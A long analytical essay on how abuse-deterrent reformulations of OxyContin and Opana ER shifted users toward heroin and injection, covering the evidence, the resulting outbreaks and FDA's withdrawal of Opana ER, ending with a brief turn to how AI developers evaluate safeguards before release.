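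A hypothetical example with two states shows how δ is calculated. In both, heroin kills 1 person per 100,000 before the reformulation. Afterwards, the rate rises to 3.75 in the state where 1 percent of people had used OxyContin non-medically, and to 2.5 in the state where 0.5 percent had. The first state's rate rose by 1.25 more than the second's, and its rate of non-medical use was half a percentage point higher, so δ is 1.25 divided by 0.5, or 2.5. In a state with no non-medical OxyContin use, the heroin death rate would have risen by only 0.25.

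The real results followed this pattern closely. Before 2010, a state's OxyContin use was almost unrelated to its heroin deaths (correlation 0.019), and heroin deaths in high-use and low-use states followed the same trend. The trends diverged in 2011. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin use was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, compared with an average rate of about 1 before the reformulation. Meanwhile, non-medical OxyContin use fell by nearly half in the states where it had been highest and rose slightly where it had been lowest.

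Heroin deaths per person rose by 101 percent between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues estimated that they would have risen by 21 percent without the reformulation. They therefore claim that the reformulation caused "as much as 80%" of the increase. The 21 percent is their estimate for a state with no earlier OxyContin use. No such state exists, so the estimate depends on extending a straight line beyond the data. The evidence that heroin deaths rose more in states with high OxyContin use is much stronger than the evidence for the 80 percent figure.

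They found no significant change in total overdose deaths and concluded that the reformulation "simply shifted deaths from one drug to another". The estimates were too imprecise to show that the gains and losses cancelled out exactly, and most pointed towards a small increase in deaths.

### What would break the comparison

The method fails if something else happened around 2010 that also affected high-OxyContin states most. The obvious candidate is the closing of Florida's pill mills, clinics that had supplied pills to much of the eastern United States. Leaving out Florida barely changed the estimate. Also leaving out Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of Florida's pills are thought to have gone, reduced it from 2.5 to 2.2. An analysis of western states alone gave 2.7, but with far less data.

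Other policies against opioids should have affected all prescription painkillers, not only OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues therefore added each state's non-medical use of painkillers in general to the model. If a broad crackdown had driven people to heroin, this measure should have predicted the rise in heroin deaths. It did not, while OxyContin use still did. Changes in unemployment, house prices and the price of heroin could not explain the difference between states either.

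None of these checks can rule out an unmeasured cause. But any such cause must have correlated with the earlier popularity of one brand of painkiller, had no visible effect on heroin deaths before 2010, and begun just as that brand changed.

Evans and colleagues tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as the point where the trend in monthly national heroin deaths changed. September 2010, the month after Purdue switched tablets, fitted the data best. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010, while none of the seven other opioids in the same federal database showed a significant downward break that quarter. A general change in how doctors prescribed would probably have affected some of those drugs too.

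They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths, a measure of how easy heroin was to find, had been above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both had been high, fast enough to double the old rate in about a year and a half. Growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not slow in those states. It did slow after the reformulation in states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin.

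The tablet was identical in both groups of states, but it seems to have saved lives only where heroin was hard to get. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for anyone designing a deterrent, because the share of people who switch depends on what other drugs they can get, and no test of the tablet can measure that.

Evans and colleagues' summary states that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", which goes somewhat further than their data. They found only that they could not reject one-for-one replacement nationally. Ethan Lieber, one of the three, explained to Axios in *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) that deaths from opioids other than heroin had climbed steadily until August 2010 and then levelled off until late 2013. The "prevented" deaths are those that would have occurred if the climb had continued.

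### Putting numbers into the rule

If heroin deaths replaced prescription opioid deaths one for one, the share of deterred users who switched to heroin, multiplied by how many times as deadly heroin was, would be about 1. If heroin was 3.3 times as deadly, about 30 percent of deterred users must have switched to it.

Alpert and colleagues' comparison of states suggests a worse outcome. They estimated that each percentage point by which the reformulation cut non-medical OxyContin use led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. One percentage point of 100,000 people is 1,000 people, so the estimate implies about three more heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped using OxyContin. At the average risk of 0.15 percent, 1.5 of those 1,000 people would have died of painkiller overdoses each year. Dividing 3.1 by 1.5 gives an s × r of about 2.

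The two figures are compatible if the people who gave up OxyContin had about twice the average risk, which is plausible for people who crushed and injected it. Surveys also miss some drug use, which could raise or lower the result. The calculation is too rough to choose between 1 and 2, but either figure suggests that the new tablet reduced overdose deaths little, if at all, in its first three years.

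### Fentanyl, cocaine and the years after 2013

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the state comparison to 2017. States with more OxyContin use before the reformulation had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall, although Powell and Pacula had expected the harm to fade as fewer people started on OxyContin. They argue that the reformulation gave illegal drug markets many new customers, and that these markets then grew and changed in ways that killed more people than the original switch to heroin.

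According to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, overdose deaths rose by 27 per 100,000 between 2009 and 2017 in the ten states with the largest increases, and by less than one per 100,000 in the ten with the smallest. But the states were grouped by how much their overdose deaths rose, so the gap between the groups does not measure the effect of the reformulated tablet.

The cocaine result can be interpreted in two ways. In their 2018 paper, Alpert and colleagues used cocaine deaths to check their method, because there was no obvious reason for a change to OxyContin to affect them, and they found no effect up to 2013. When cocaine deaths later rose faster in the same states, Powell and Pacula treated the rise as a further consequence of the reformulation. They had reason to, since more than 70 percent of cocaine deaths in 2017 also involved a synthetic opioid such as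 fentanyl. A sceptic could reply that something else was by then driving up overdoses of every kind in those states.

The longer the period, the harder it is to rule out such a force. Fentanyl did not reach every state at the same time, and if it reached high-OxyContin states first, the method would attribute fentanyl deaths to the reformulated tablet. Powell and Pacula point out that neighbouring states often had very different rates of OxyContin use, which makes a simple regional explanation less likely. Still, the case that the reformulation raised heroin deaths by 2013 is stronger than the case that it raised total deaths by 2017.

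### Infections, arrests and children

Counting only deaths understates the harm of switching to heroin. People who inject can catch hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, from shared equipment. Powell and Pacula cite their 2019 study with Alpert and a 2019 paper by Beheshti as evidence that the move to illegal drugs spread infectious disease and raised heroin overdoses. They note that such infections would be a harm of the reformulation even if overdoses had stayed the same.

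*OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* (Zhao and Sun, 2026) applied the state comparison to crime and family hardship between 2001 and 2019. In the preferred model, each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin use was associated with 116 more drug arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015. The average before the reformulation was 477. But a full percentage point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference between states, the increase was about 32 arrests, or 7 percent.

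These arrest estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. A simpler comparison gives them some support. Compared with the third of states with the lowest OxyContin use, arrests rose by 112 more per 100,000 in the highest third and by 60 more in the middle third. Arrests also depend on what the police choose to pursue, so a rise in arrests need not mean an equal rise in drug use.

Zhao and Sun also report more car theft, which they attribute to people stealing to pay for heroin. This finding is much less convincing. The effect becomes significant in their preferred model only in 2016, six years after the reformulation, and they found no significant effect on burglary, other theft or property crime as a whole once they allowed for earlier trends. When they repeated the analysis as if the reformulation had happened in 2006, the estimates for car theft were larger than those for the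 actual reformulation over the same number of years. They count this as a successful check because the 2006 estimates were not statistically significant, but those estimates were so imprecise that the check could hardly have failed.

Zhao and Sun found no significant effect on child maltreatment or on the use of food pantries. Both measures cover the whole population, and most families had no connection to OxyContin, so even serious harm to the children of people who switched to heroin might not show up. Records of children whose carers abused drugs would have made a better test, but Zhao and Sun could not get them for the whole period.

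### The case against blaming the tablet

Heroin use was already rising before 2010, so Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that neither the reformulation nor other opioid policies could be the main cause of the heroin epidemic. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had risen slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain why deaths suddenly rose much faster after 2010. Their reply is convincing about the timing. However, the earlier rise does suggest that some OxyContin users would eventually have used heroin anyway, in which case the reformulation made them start sooner.

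Evans and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever used heroin. Yet 79 percent of current heroin users had started with painkillers. Both can be true because, at the end of the period they studied, about ten times as many people abused painkillers as used heroin. If 2 percent of the larger group switched, the number of heroin users would grow by a fifth. The break-even rule depends on the share of deterred users who switch, and deterred users were a small and unusually committed part of everyone who used painkillers recreationally.

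A better objection is that heroin had become cheaper and easier to buy. Evans and colleagues report that a pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 but under $500 by 2012, adjusted for inflation. Mexican suppliers had also spread from the cities into suburbs and rural areas, where customers could order heroin by phone for delivery. Figures in *Intertwined Epidemics*, a study of hospital admissions for overdose from 1993 to 2009, imply that even before the reformulation, heroin cost roughly half as much as an equivalent dose of street OxyContin, or less.

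Cheap heroin explains why so many people could switch to it, but prices did not fall abruptly in August 2010. Evans and colleagues calculated that the small drop between 2010 and 2012 could account for the rise in deaths only if demand grew by more than 15 percent for every 1 percent cut in price. Price does not measure how easy heroin was to get, though. Dealers had good reason to expand where many people already depended on pills, and some of that expansion would have happened even if the old tablet had stayed on sale.

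Users also describe a more gradual change than the economists do. For *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022) interviewed 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin who used heroin or fentanyl, or abused prescription opioids. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 had moved on to heroin or fentanyl. They described growing tolerance, and said pills became scarce and expensive between about 2010 and 2016 as doctors grew reluctant to prescribe them. In this account, the new OxyContin was one of several changes that pushed people toward heroin or fentanyl.

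The interviewers found many of these people through treatment and harm reduction services, so the sample can't show what proportion of all users switched. Most were also recalling events from years earlier. But their account fits some of the statistical evidence. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold by the end of 2014 in states that had relied on Florida's pill mills and 3.5-fold elsewhere. They also found that the closure of the mills could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the states that had relied on them.

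Not every study finds substitution. Zhao and Sun cite work by Wolff and colleagues that found no significant effect of the reformulation on how many people started using heroin. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in deaths unless much of that rise came from people who had already tried heroin and began to use it more or returned to it. Their deaths would count as substitution deaths even though they were not new heroin users.

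The evidence supports the view that the reformulation set off the sharp rise in heroin deaths after 2010. It could do so because heroin was already cheap and widely available, and other restrictions on pills then added to the effect. How much each factor contributed is still uncertain.

### Existing users and people who never start

These estimates are all strongly unfavorable to the new tablet because they concern people who were already abusing OxyContin when it changed. A teenager who first encountered OxyContin in 2012 had no habit to maintain, and might have found the tablet hard to crush and lost interest without looking for a substitute. For such people, s may be close to zero.

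The example of 100 users can include them. Suppose that switching to the more harmful drug still adds 30 units of harm a year, but the new tablet also keeps 10 people a year from starting, each of whom would have suffered one unit of harm a year from then on. By the third year, 30 people have avoided the drug, and the yearly gains equal the yearly losses. By the end of the fifth year, the total gains equal the total losses. If the tablet kept only two people a year from starting, the total gains would take 29 years to equal the total losses.

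Evans and colleagues estimate that recreational use of painkillers fell by 17 percent between 2010 and 2014, and think the total number of people abusing painkillers or heroin probably fell too. But they roughly calculate that the eventual benefit would be only about 120 fewer overdose deaths a year, and they expect fentanyl to reduce it further. They also warn that the transition could take a decade or more, because people who die of heroin overdoses typically die five to ten years after they start using it.

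The reformulation may still have kept some people from starting on OxyContin, although Powell and Pacula's results show no such benefit in the death rate by 2017. It did nothing for people who started directly on heroin, and Dickson-Gomez and colleagues note that a growing number of users had done so since 2005. If the reformulation also helped the heroin market expand, as Powell and Pacula believe, it may have led some people to start using heroin while protecting others.

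Alpert and colleagues suggest that a deterrent may do more good in a country whose opioid problem is only beginning, because there would be fewer dependent users who might switch to other drugs and more potential users to protect. By 2010, the United States already had millions of people who abused painkillers.

Alpert and colleagues favour treatment for people who were already dependent, including medication that reduces the need for opioids. In the rule, treatment lowers s by giving people who dislike the new tablet an alternative to heroin. But Purdue switched tablets without public notice, so doctors and clinics had no date to prepare for. When the heroin findings came out in 2018, FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, acknowledged that street drugs were often the cheapest substitute for people with an addiction. He told Axios that this was why the agency wanted more money to intercept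 illegal opioids sent by post.

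## How reformulated Opana ER moved users from snorting to injection

Some people who gave up OxyContin moved to Opana ER instead of heroin. Endo Pharmaceuticals had sold Opana ER, an extended-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone, since 2006, and users could still crush it. Endo's *Citizen Petition* (2012), a formal request to FDA, cites a study of treatment patients in which abuse of extended-release oxymorphone rose by about 139 percent after Purdue changed its OxyContin tablet. Endo then made Opana ER harder to crush as well. Snorting fell, but a growing share of the people who still abused the tablet injected it.

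### Approval without a deterrence claim

Endo applied to sell the new tablet in July 2010. FDA turned down the application, and Nallani's *Clinical Pharmacology Review* lists Endo's June 2011 resubmission as a response to that decision. FDA approved the tablet on 9 December 2011. Like reformulated OxyContin, it contained the gel-forming polymer polyethylene oxide.

FDA never certified reformulated Opana ER as abuse-deterrent. According to *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017), a talk by FDA staff to the agency's advisers, FDA examined Endo's laboratory and human studies before approving the tablet as a painkiller and decided that they did not support a deterrence claim. Pink Sheet's *No Abuse-Resistance Claim For Endo’s Opana ER Reformulation* reported this at the time.

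When Endo (2011) announced the tablet's approval, it accurately described the product as "designed to be crush-resistant", which many readers would have taken to mean "abuse-deterrent". More than five years later, the medical news site Medscape still called the product "abuse-deterrent" when it reported that FDA wanted it withdrawn (Brooks, 2017, *FDA Asks Endo Pharma to Take Opana ER Off the Market*). FDA's *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information* states that the drug did not meet the agency's standards for that description.

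### The petition against generics

Endo replaced the old tablet with the new one in the first months of 2012. By then FDA had approved two generic versions of the old tablet, and Impax, which made one of them, could start selling it in January 2013 under a patent licence from Endo. Opana ER had earned $384 million in 2011, according to GaBI Online's *FDA rejects Endo petition to stop Opana ER generics*.

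In August 2012 Endo asked FDA to rule that the old tablet had been discontinued for safety reasons, refuse to approve new generics of it, and withdraw existing generic approvals (FDA, 2013). Endo argued that the new tablet resisted crushing by the tools abusers commonly used, and that its contents were hard to draw into a syringe. It also cited company data in which the new tablet's abuse rate was 79 percent lower than that of the generics.

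On 10 May 2013, FDA refused to find that the original Opana ER had been discontinued for safety reasons, less than a month after it had decided the same question in Purdue's favour. It agreed that the new Opana ER was harder to crush. But the slow-release mechanism failed under other kinds of manipulation, and users could still prepare the tablet for snorting with common tools. *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons* (Karst, 2013) quotes FDA as saying that some data suggested the new tablet was easier to prepare for injection than the old one.

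FDA was just as critical of Endo's evidence from actual use. *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that the agency found small samples, confusion between products and "possibly artificially elevated baseline abuse rates". The elevated baseline probably refers to the period after August 2010, when people leaving OxyContin pushed up abuse of the old Opana ER. Almost any later figure would look like an improvement compared with that peak.

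Endo had also applied in February 2013 for a label describing deterrent properties. BioCentury's *FDA denies Endo petition* reported that FDA refused that request at the same time as the petition. Endo applied again in January 2016, but only for a claim about snorting. FDA planned to put the request to its advisers, but Endo withdrew it that August and FDA cancelled the meeting, much as had happened with Purdue in 2015. This time, though, FDA convened its advisers without an application, in March 2017, to discuss whether Opana ER's benefits still outweighed its risks.

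### A good result for snorting

The 2016 request included EN3288-114, a drug-liking study that FDA had asked for. Each subject snorted four preparations: manipulated new Opana ER containing 7.5 mg of oxymorphone, the same amount of pure oxymorphone powder, a manipulated placebo tablet, and a placebo powder. Fields and her FDA colleagues reported scores for 38 people.

The table gives the mean peak scores. The last two columns show how much of the powder's appeal above neutral the new tablet removed and the equivalent figure from OTR 1018, Purdue's study of OxyContin.

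| Measure | New Opana ER | Oxymorphone powder | Appeal removed | OxyContin's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking at this moment | 70.3 | 87.8 | 46% | 23% |
| Overall liking | 60.7 | 81.8 | 66% | 43% |
| Willingness to take again | 59.8 | 81.7 | 69% | 62% |

On FDA's primary measure, Opana ER did twice as well as OxyContin. It would probably also have passed the test in FDA's 2015 guidance with a threshold of 30 percent, which OxyContin would have failed. The test would have required a margin of 11.3 points, and the observed difference was 17.5. Judging by the spread of the scores, that is just enough to pass at the 2.5 percent level. Blood levels were consistent with the ratings. Peak concentration was 53 percent lower than with the powder and came after an hour and a half instead of 15 minutes.

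The comparison is rough because the two trials used different drugs at different doses. EN3288-114 also did not test the old Opana ER, so it could not directly measure how much less people liked the new tablet than the old one. The 7.5 mg dose was small. The largest tablet contained 40 mg, so a user disappointed by a small amount could have snorted more.

Even so, the FDA reviewer who presented the study thought it predicted less snorting of Opana ER, and snorting did fall. But the FDA later asked the maker to withdraw the tablet with the better liking scores.

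### What the chemists could get into a syringe

The laboratory tests of injection were much less favourable. Testers measured what share of the oxymorphone in a 40 mg tablet they could extract into a small volume of liquid. FDA again published the results in code. Some tests added a preliminary step that FDA calls pre-treatment.

| Tests | New Opana ER | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Endo, 2010 | 26% | Old Opana ER: 0.4% |
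| Endo, 2016, same conditions | 26–40% | Reformulated OxyContin: 42–46%; two generics: 61–80% |
| Endo, 2016, with pre-treatment | 50%, or 67% in a liquid that could not be filtered | Two generics: 58% |
| FDA, 2016, without pre-treatment | Up to 44% | None reported |
| FDA, 2016, with pre-treatment | Up to 79% | None reported |

FDA's chemists extracted far more oxymorphone from the tablet than Endo's did. They recovered up to 32 mg from a single tablet and described the pre-treated samples as easy to draw through a needle. The crush resistance that Endo had advertised offered little protection against extraction, since without pre-treatment FDA's chemists recovered about as much drug from whole tablets as from broken ones.

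The new tablet yielded less drug than either generic, and slightly less than reformulated OxyContin, whose label says its properties should make injection difficult. But it yielded 65 times as much as the old Opana ER, which turned into a "highly viscous clotted gel" that testers could hardly draw up. If this result is typical, the old tablet was hard to inject even though Endo had not designed it to deter abuse, and the reformulation removed that accidental protection.

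Endo compared its two tablets under only one set of conditions, which is weak support for that conclusion. Some people injected the old version, so they must have found conditions that worked better. Still, the result was in Endo's July 2010 application, and it contradicted the idea that the new tablet would be harder to abuse by every route. Two years later, Endo told FDA in its petition that "poor syringeability" was one of the tablet's characteristics.

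### Why low potency by mouth led to the needle

Only about 10 percent of a swallowed dose of oxymorphone reaches the blood, so someone who swallows a 40 mg tablet slowly absorbs about 4 mg. If a user can inject even 26 percent of the same tablet, 10.4 mg directly enters the bloodstream.

In a small pilot study, volunteers who snorted 7.5 mg of oxymorphone powder gave it a mean peak liking score of 96 out of 100. James Tolliver, an FDA pharmacologist, reasoned that injecting the same amount, or possibly less, would also produce a strong effect, since some of a snorted dose never reaches the blood. Extraction tests by FDA's chemists had shown that one tablet could supply that amount. He told the advisers that the pilot study, the extraction tests and the weak effect of swallowed oxymorphone together "might predict a shift to the intravenous route" among some users.

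The same reasoning helps explain why OxyContin users did not move to injection as Opana ER users did. Endo's tests extracted slightly more of the drug from reformulated OxyContin than from Opana ER, so by that measure OxyContin was no harder to inject. But the body absorbs swallowed oxycodone much better than swallowed oxymorphone. People who could no longer snort OxyContin comfortably could still get a strong effect by swallowing it, whereas swallowing Opana ER had little effect. The percentage extracted in a laboratory therefore has to be interpreted alongside how well the user's other options work.

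FDA's testing system had no stage for combining results across routes of abuse. Each study covered one route, and the new tablet's resistance to snorting was part of what made injection more attractive. An evaluation that scores an AI safeguard separately against each kind of attack could similarly miss attackers switching from one kind to another.

### What happened to each route

FDA's advisers saw data from three monitoring systems, one based on calls to poison centres and two on people entering or being assessed for treatment. The clearest figures come from the poison centres and a survey of people entering treatment for opioid addiction. In both, the later period runs from July 2013 to June 2016.

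| Measure | Before the new tablet | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre calls about abuse of Opana ER that involved snorting or inhaling | 98 of 290 | 39 of 190 |
| The same calls that involved injection | 19 of 290 | 53 of 190 |
| Share of Opana ER abusers entering treatment who injected it | 17.2% | 38.1% |
| Share of everyone surveyed who injected it | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Reports of injection per 100,000 tablets dispensed | 0.18 | 0.57 |

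The poison-centre figures cover two years before the reformulation and three years after it. Calls about abuse of Opana ER fell from 145 to 63 a year, and calls about snorting fell from 49 to 13. Calls about injection rose from about 10 to 18 a year. An analyst who counted only total abuse calls would have reported a 56 percent fall and judged the new tablet a success.

The share of users who inject could rise without anyone changing route, because if many people who snorted Opana ER stopped, those who had always injected it would make up more of the remainder. The last two rows of the table are stronger evidence, because they show more injection among all the people surveyed and per tablet sold. Jana McAninch, the FDA epidemiologist who presented the data, called them "compelling" evidence that the reformulation had caused a shift from snorting to injection among people who abused the drug.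 The shift followed the launch, appeared in several data sources and was not nearly as large for other opioids.

She was less certain that the new tablet had led to more injection overall. Injection of Opana ER had started to rise before the reformulation. In one of the studies, people also injected generic oxymorphone, which had no deterrent features, about as often as Opana ER, relative to the number of tablets sold. So some people who moved from snorting to injecting the new tablet might have begun injecting the old one anyway. FDA could say with some confidence that the pattern of abuse had changed, but it could not say how many more people were injecting as a result.

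### Whether Tennessee was an anomaly

Endo accepted that injection had risen in Tennessee but argued that the state was an exception. Harris Rotman, its head of US regulatory affairs, told the advisers that injection had since stabilised there and was stable or falling elsewhere, according to Scrip's *FDA Moves On Endo’s Opana ER Unlikely To Sweep Up Other Opioids* (2017). He also said the trends were hard to interpret because the OxyContin reformulation had sent new users to Opana ER and generic oxymorphone had come onto the market.

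Tennessee was unusual. In 2015 its pharmacies filled 18.5 prescriptions for extended-release oxymorphone per 1,000 residents, nearly twice as many as in North Carolina, the next highest state. Tennessee also distorted one of the main studies, which used assessments from treatment centres across the country. The rates below are calculated from counts that Fields and her colleagues gave the advisers.

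| | Assessments before | Abusing Opana ER | Assessments after | Abusing Opana ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 4,695 | 8.5% | 20,964 | 6.0% |
| All other states | 201,771 | 0.58% | 147,114 | 0.29% |
| Whole network | 206,466 | 0.76% | 168,078 | 1.00% |

Reported abuse of Opana ER fell in both Tennessee and the rest of the country, but rose in the network as a whole only because Tennessee, where the rate was higher, grew from 2 percent to 12 percent of the assessments. The falls are uncertain because another 532 people in the later period reported abusing the old tablet, which Endo no longer made, and some of them had probably taken the new one. FDA therefore gave more weight to 53 sites that had taken part in every quarter, where the rate rose from 0.65 to 1.04 percent.

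FDA replied to Endo that Tennessee alone did not account for the shift from snorting to injection. Among people who abused Opana ER, the share injecting it rose both inside and outside the state. The survey of people entering treatment showed the same shift, even though Tennessee supplied only 2.3 percent of its responses before the reformulation and 2.6 percent after. West Virginia and Kentucky both had more poison-centre calls per resident about Opana ER abuse than Tennessee.

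FDA's own analysis supported Endo on one point, suggesting that Tennessee accounted for most of the increase in injection prevalence among people assessed for treatment. A national average would have described neither Tennessee nor most other states well. But an outbreak of infectious disease can start in one place where many people inject together, so the concentration in Tennessee was no reason to worry less.

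### Harm from the deterrent ingredient

In 2012, months after the new tablet went on sale, doctors in northeastern Tennessee found 15 people with an illness resembling thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, in which small clots block the finest blood vessels, destroy red blood cells and can damage organs. None of them died, but the cases were the first sign of a new danger. John Brooks of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the investigation to FDA's advisers (Brooks, 2017, *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*).

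CDC compared the patients with 28 people who did not have the illness. Seven of the 15 patients also had sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that might have confused the results, so the main analysis left them out. Of the remaining eight patients, seven had injected Opana ER, compared with eight of the 28 in the comparison group. The odds ratio divides the odds of having injected the drug in one group by the odds in the other:

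(7 ÷ 1) / (8 ÷ 20) = 17.5

The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.8 to 166, because the calculation depends on the single patient who had not injected Opana ER. With two such patients, the ratio would have been 7.5. The study therefore gave good reason to suspect the tablet but a very poor estimate of the size of the risk.

FDA scientists later found a likely mechanism by injecting guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients, without the opioid. The animals' red blood cells broke down and their kidneys were damaged, with more harm at higher doses. The scientists concluded that the main cause was polyethylene oxide, which Endo had added to make the tablet harder to abuse.

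By June 2016 FDA had received 59 reports of such blood disorders in people who had injected Opana ER. Of the 30 most recent, 17 came from North Carolina and only three from Tennessee. Scrip noted just a few reports for OxyContin, which contains the same polymer. FDA had not established why, but the polymer comes in different molecular weights, and people may have prepared the two tablets differently. The advisers also thought Opana ER's short effect might matter, since users had to inject it often and in large volumes, which could let the polymer build up in the body.

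### The HIV outbreak in Indiana

In 2015 HIV spread rapidly among people who injected drugs in rural Scott County, Indiana. Nearly all of them seem to have been injecting Opana ER. Of 148 early participants in the county's syringe programme, 131 named it as a drug they were injecting when they enrolled, and only 25 named heroin.

CDC researchers interviewed 25 people privately between June and September and held group discussions with 31. Ten of the 25 said they had HIV, and 21 said they had hepatitis C. Several explained that they had started injecting because they could no longer snort the tablet. One said the new formula "pretty much forced me to have to inject" and added, "I'd rather snort than shoot." Another had snorted OxyContin from age 18 and then the old Opana, and began injecting after finding no painkiller that could still be snorted.

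According to these accounts, at least some people switched from OxyContin to Opana ER when Purdue reformulated OxyContin, then from snorting to injecting when Endo reformulated Opana ER. Neither company would have tracked both changes by studying only its own product.

The interviews also help to explain why the virus spread so fast. Most participants said they injected on three to seven occasions a day, with two to four injections each time, which comes to somewhere between 6 and 28 injections a day. Brooks traced this to several features of the drug and the tablet:

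- Oxymorphone is potent and wears off within hours, so withdrawal was severe and users soon needed more.
- The gel took so much liquid to thin that a single portion did not fit into one syringe.
- A tablet cost about $200, so people who could not afford one pooled their money. Typically, a quarter of a tablet went round a group of several people, who often shared equipment as well.

Only the second of these came directly from the deterrent design. The first is true of oxymorphone in any form, and the third depended on the illegal market, although people would have had less need to share needles if they could still have snorted the tablet. The design made the other two problems worse by turning one dose into several injections.

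CDC interviewed only people who injected drugs, so the interviews can't show how common this path was. The tablet also couldn't have caused an HIV outbreak by itself, since the virus had to reach the group first. But a 2011 hepatitis C outbreak in New York State had already suggested that prescription opioids carried a particular risk. Among people there who injected drugs, 77 percent of those with hepatitis C had injected prescription opioids, compared with 41 percent of those without it. Opana was the prescription opioid that people named most often.

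### The vote and the withdrawal

On 14 March 2017, FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of reformulated Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Endo (2017) said that day that a number of the advisers would have kept it on the market with tighter restrictions, and later said that more than half would have. Suggestions included stronger warnings and limits on who could prescribe it.

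The advisers expected people to move to other products if Opana ER disappeared, including the generic oxymorphone that FDA had refused to block in 2013. Some thought this would still be an improvement, because people would probably snort the generics, which worried them less than injection. This was the break-even rule in reverse, with people switching to something less dangerous. But it was a hopeful reading of the data, since FDA had just shown the advisers that people injected the generics too.

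On 8 June, FDA asked Endo to withdraw the tablet and said it would withdraw its approval if Endo refused. FDA (2017) said this was the first time it had taken steps to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said the agency would weigh an opioid's risks "not only for its intended patient population" but also for people who misused it.

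Endo (2017) replied that FDA's request did not cast doubt on the drug's safety or effectiveness when patients took it as prescribed, and FDA had not said otherwise. They disagreed about whether a company should lose a product that worked for patients because other people misused it.

Endo agreed to the withdrawal on 6 July. RAPS's *Endo pulls opioid from US market at FDA's request* (2017) puts Opana ER's 2016 sales at $158.9 million, less than half of the 2011 figure. Endo stopped making the tablet immediately and promised to ship none after 1 September. Summaries accompanying Pink Sheet's *Opana ER* suggest that the experience later made FDA more cautious about another opioid, Remoxy. The chief executive of Remoxy's developer said that comparing his product with Opana ER "borders on slanderous".

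### What FDA could have known in 2011

Much of the evidence that pointed to injection existed before FDA approved the new tablet. Pharmacologists knew that the body absorbs little of the oxymorphone a person swallows. FDA had anecdotal reports from the 1960s and 1970s of people injecting an earlier oxymorphone tablet, also made by Endo. The laboratory comparison that favoured the old Opana ER had been in Endo's application since July 2010.

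*Abuse risks and routes of administration of different prescription opioid compounds* (Butler, Black and colleagues, 2011) was published in October 2011, two months before the approval. It used data from 59,792 people entering treatment in 2009 to provide a baseline of how people took different opioids, including extended-release oxymorphone, for evaluating tamper-resistant products. In the second half of 2011, about one in six people entering treatment who abused Opana ER were already injecting it.

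FDA's chemists did not report their own extraction tests until the summer of 2016, more than four years after the launch. The tests did not require the tablet to be on sale, and if the chemists had run them in 2010 or 2011, FDA might have learned before approval that most of the drug could end up in a syringe. The chemists may have learned about the pre-treatment from users, though, in which case earlier tests would have extracted less. Even without the pre-treatment, they extracted 44 percent of the drug, more than Endo had reported.

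Other consequences were much harder to foresee. FDA had approved polyethylene oxide in tablets meant to be swallowed, and no one seems to have expected it to damage the blood of people who injected it. Nobody could have predicted an HIV outbreak in a particular county. The liking study that completed Tolliver's argument came years later, and the three findings are easier to connect once the outcome is known.

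Refusing the new tablet could also have done harm, because the old one would have stayed on sale while people who could no longer crush OxyContin were turning to it. In December 2011 FDA had good reason to suspect that some users would start injecting the new tablet, but it could not tell whether they would outnumber the people the tablet deterred. FDA could have approved the tablet on condition that Endo track injection separately from the first day, with an agreed rate of injection at which FDA would step in.

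The delay after 2013 is harder to defend. By May of that year, CDC had published its findings from Tennessee, and FDA had written of the "troubling possibility" that more people were injecting the new tablet than the old one. Because of that concern, FDA refused Endo a label claim and protection from generics, but it left the tablet on the market for four more years, during which the Indiana outbreak happened. FDA was right to demand good evidence before letting Endo claim a benefit. In practice, it also waited for good evidence of harm, and the data it finally acted on came largely from people who were already injecting.

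## Testing AI safeguards before release

When FDA assessed Opana ER, it at least knew what kinds of evidence to ask for. AI developers have no shared standard for evidence. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Still, the leading developers use similar methods. They describe an attacker, have people and software act as that attacker, pay outsiders who find weaknesses, and argue in writing that the remaining risk is low.

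### Deciding who the attacker is

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep attackers out, some deny harmful help to those who get in, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside parties gathering or checking it.
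4. Plan to test again regularly, because people keep finding new bypasses.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement that testers can check. For example, if a usage policy forbids people from using a model for cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so.

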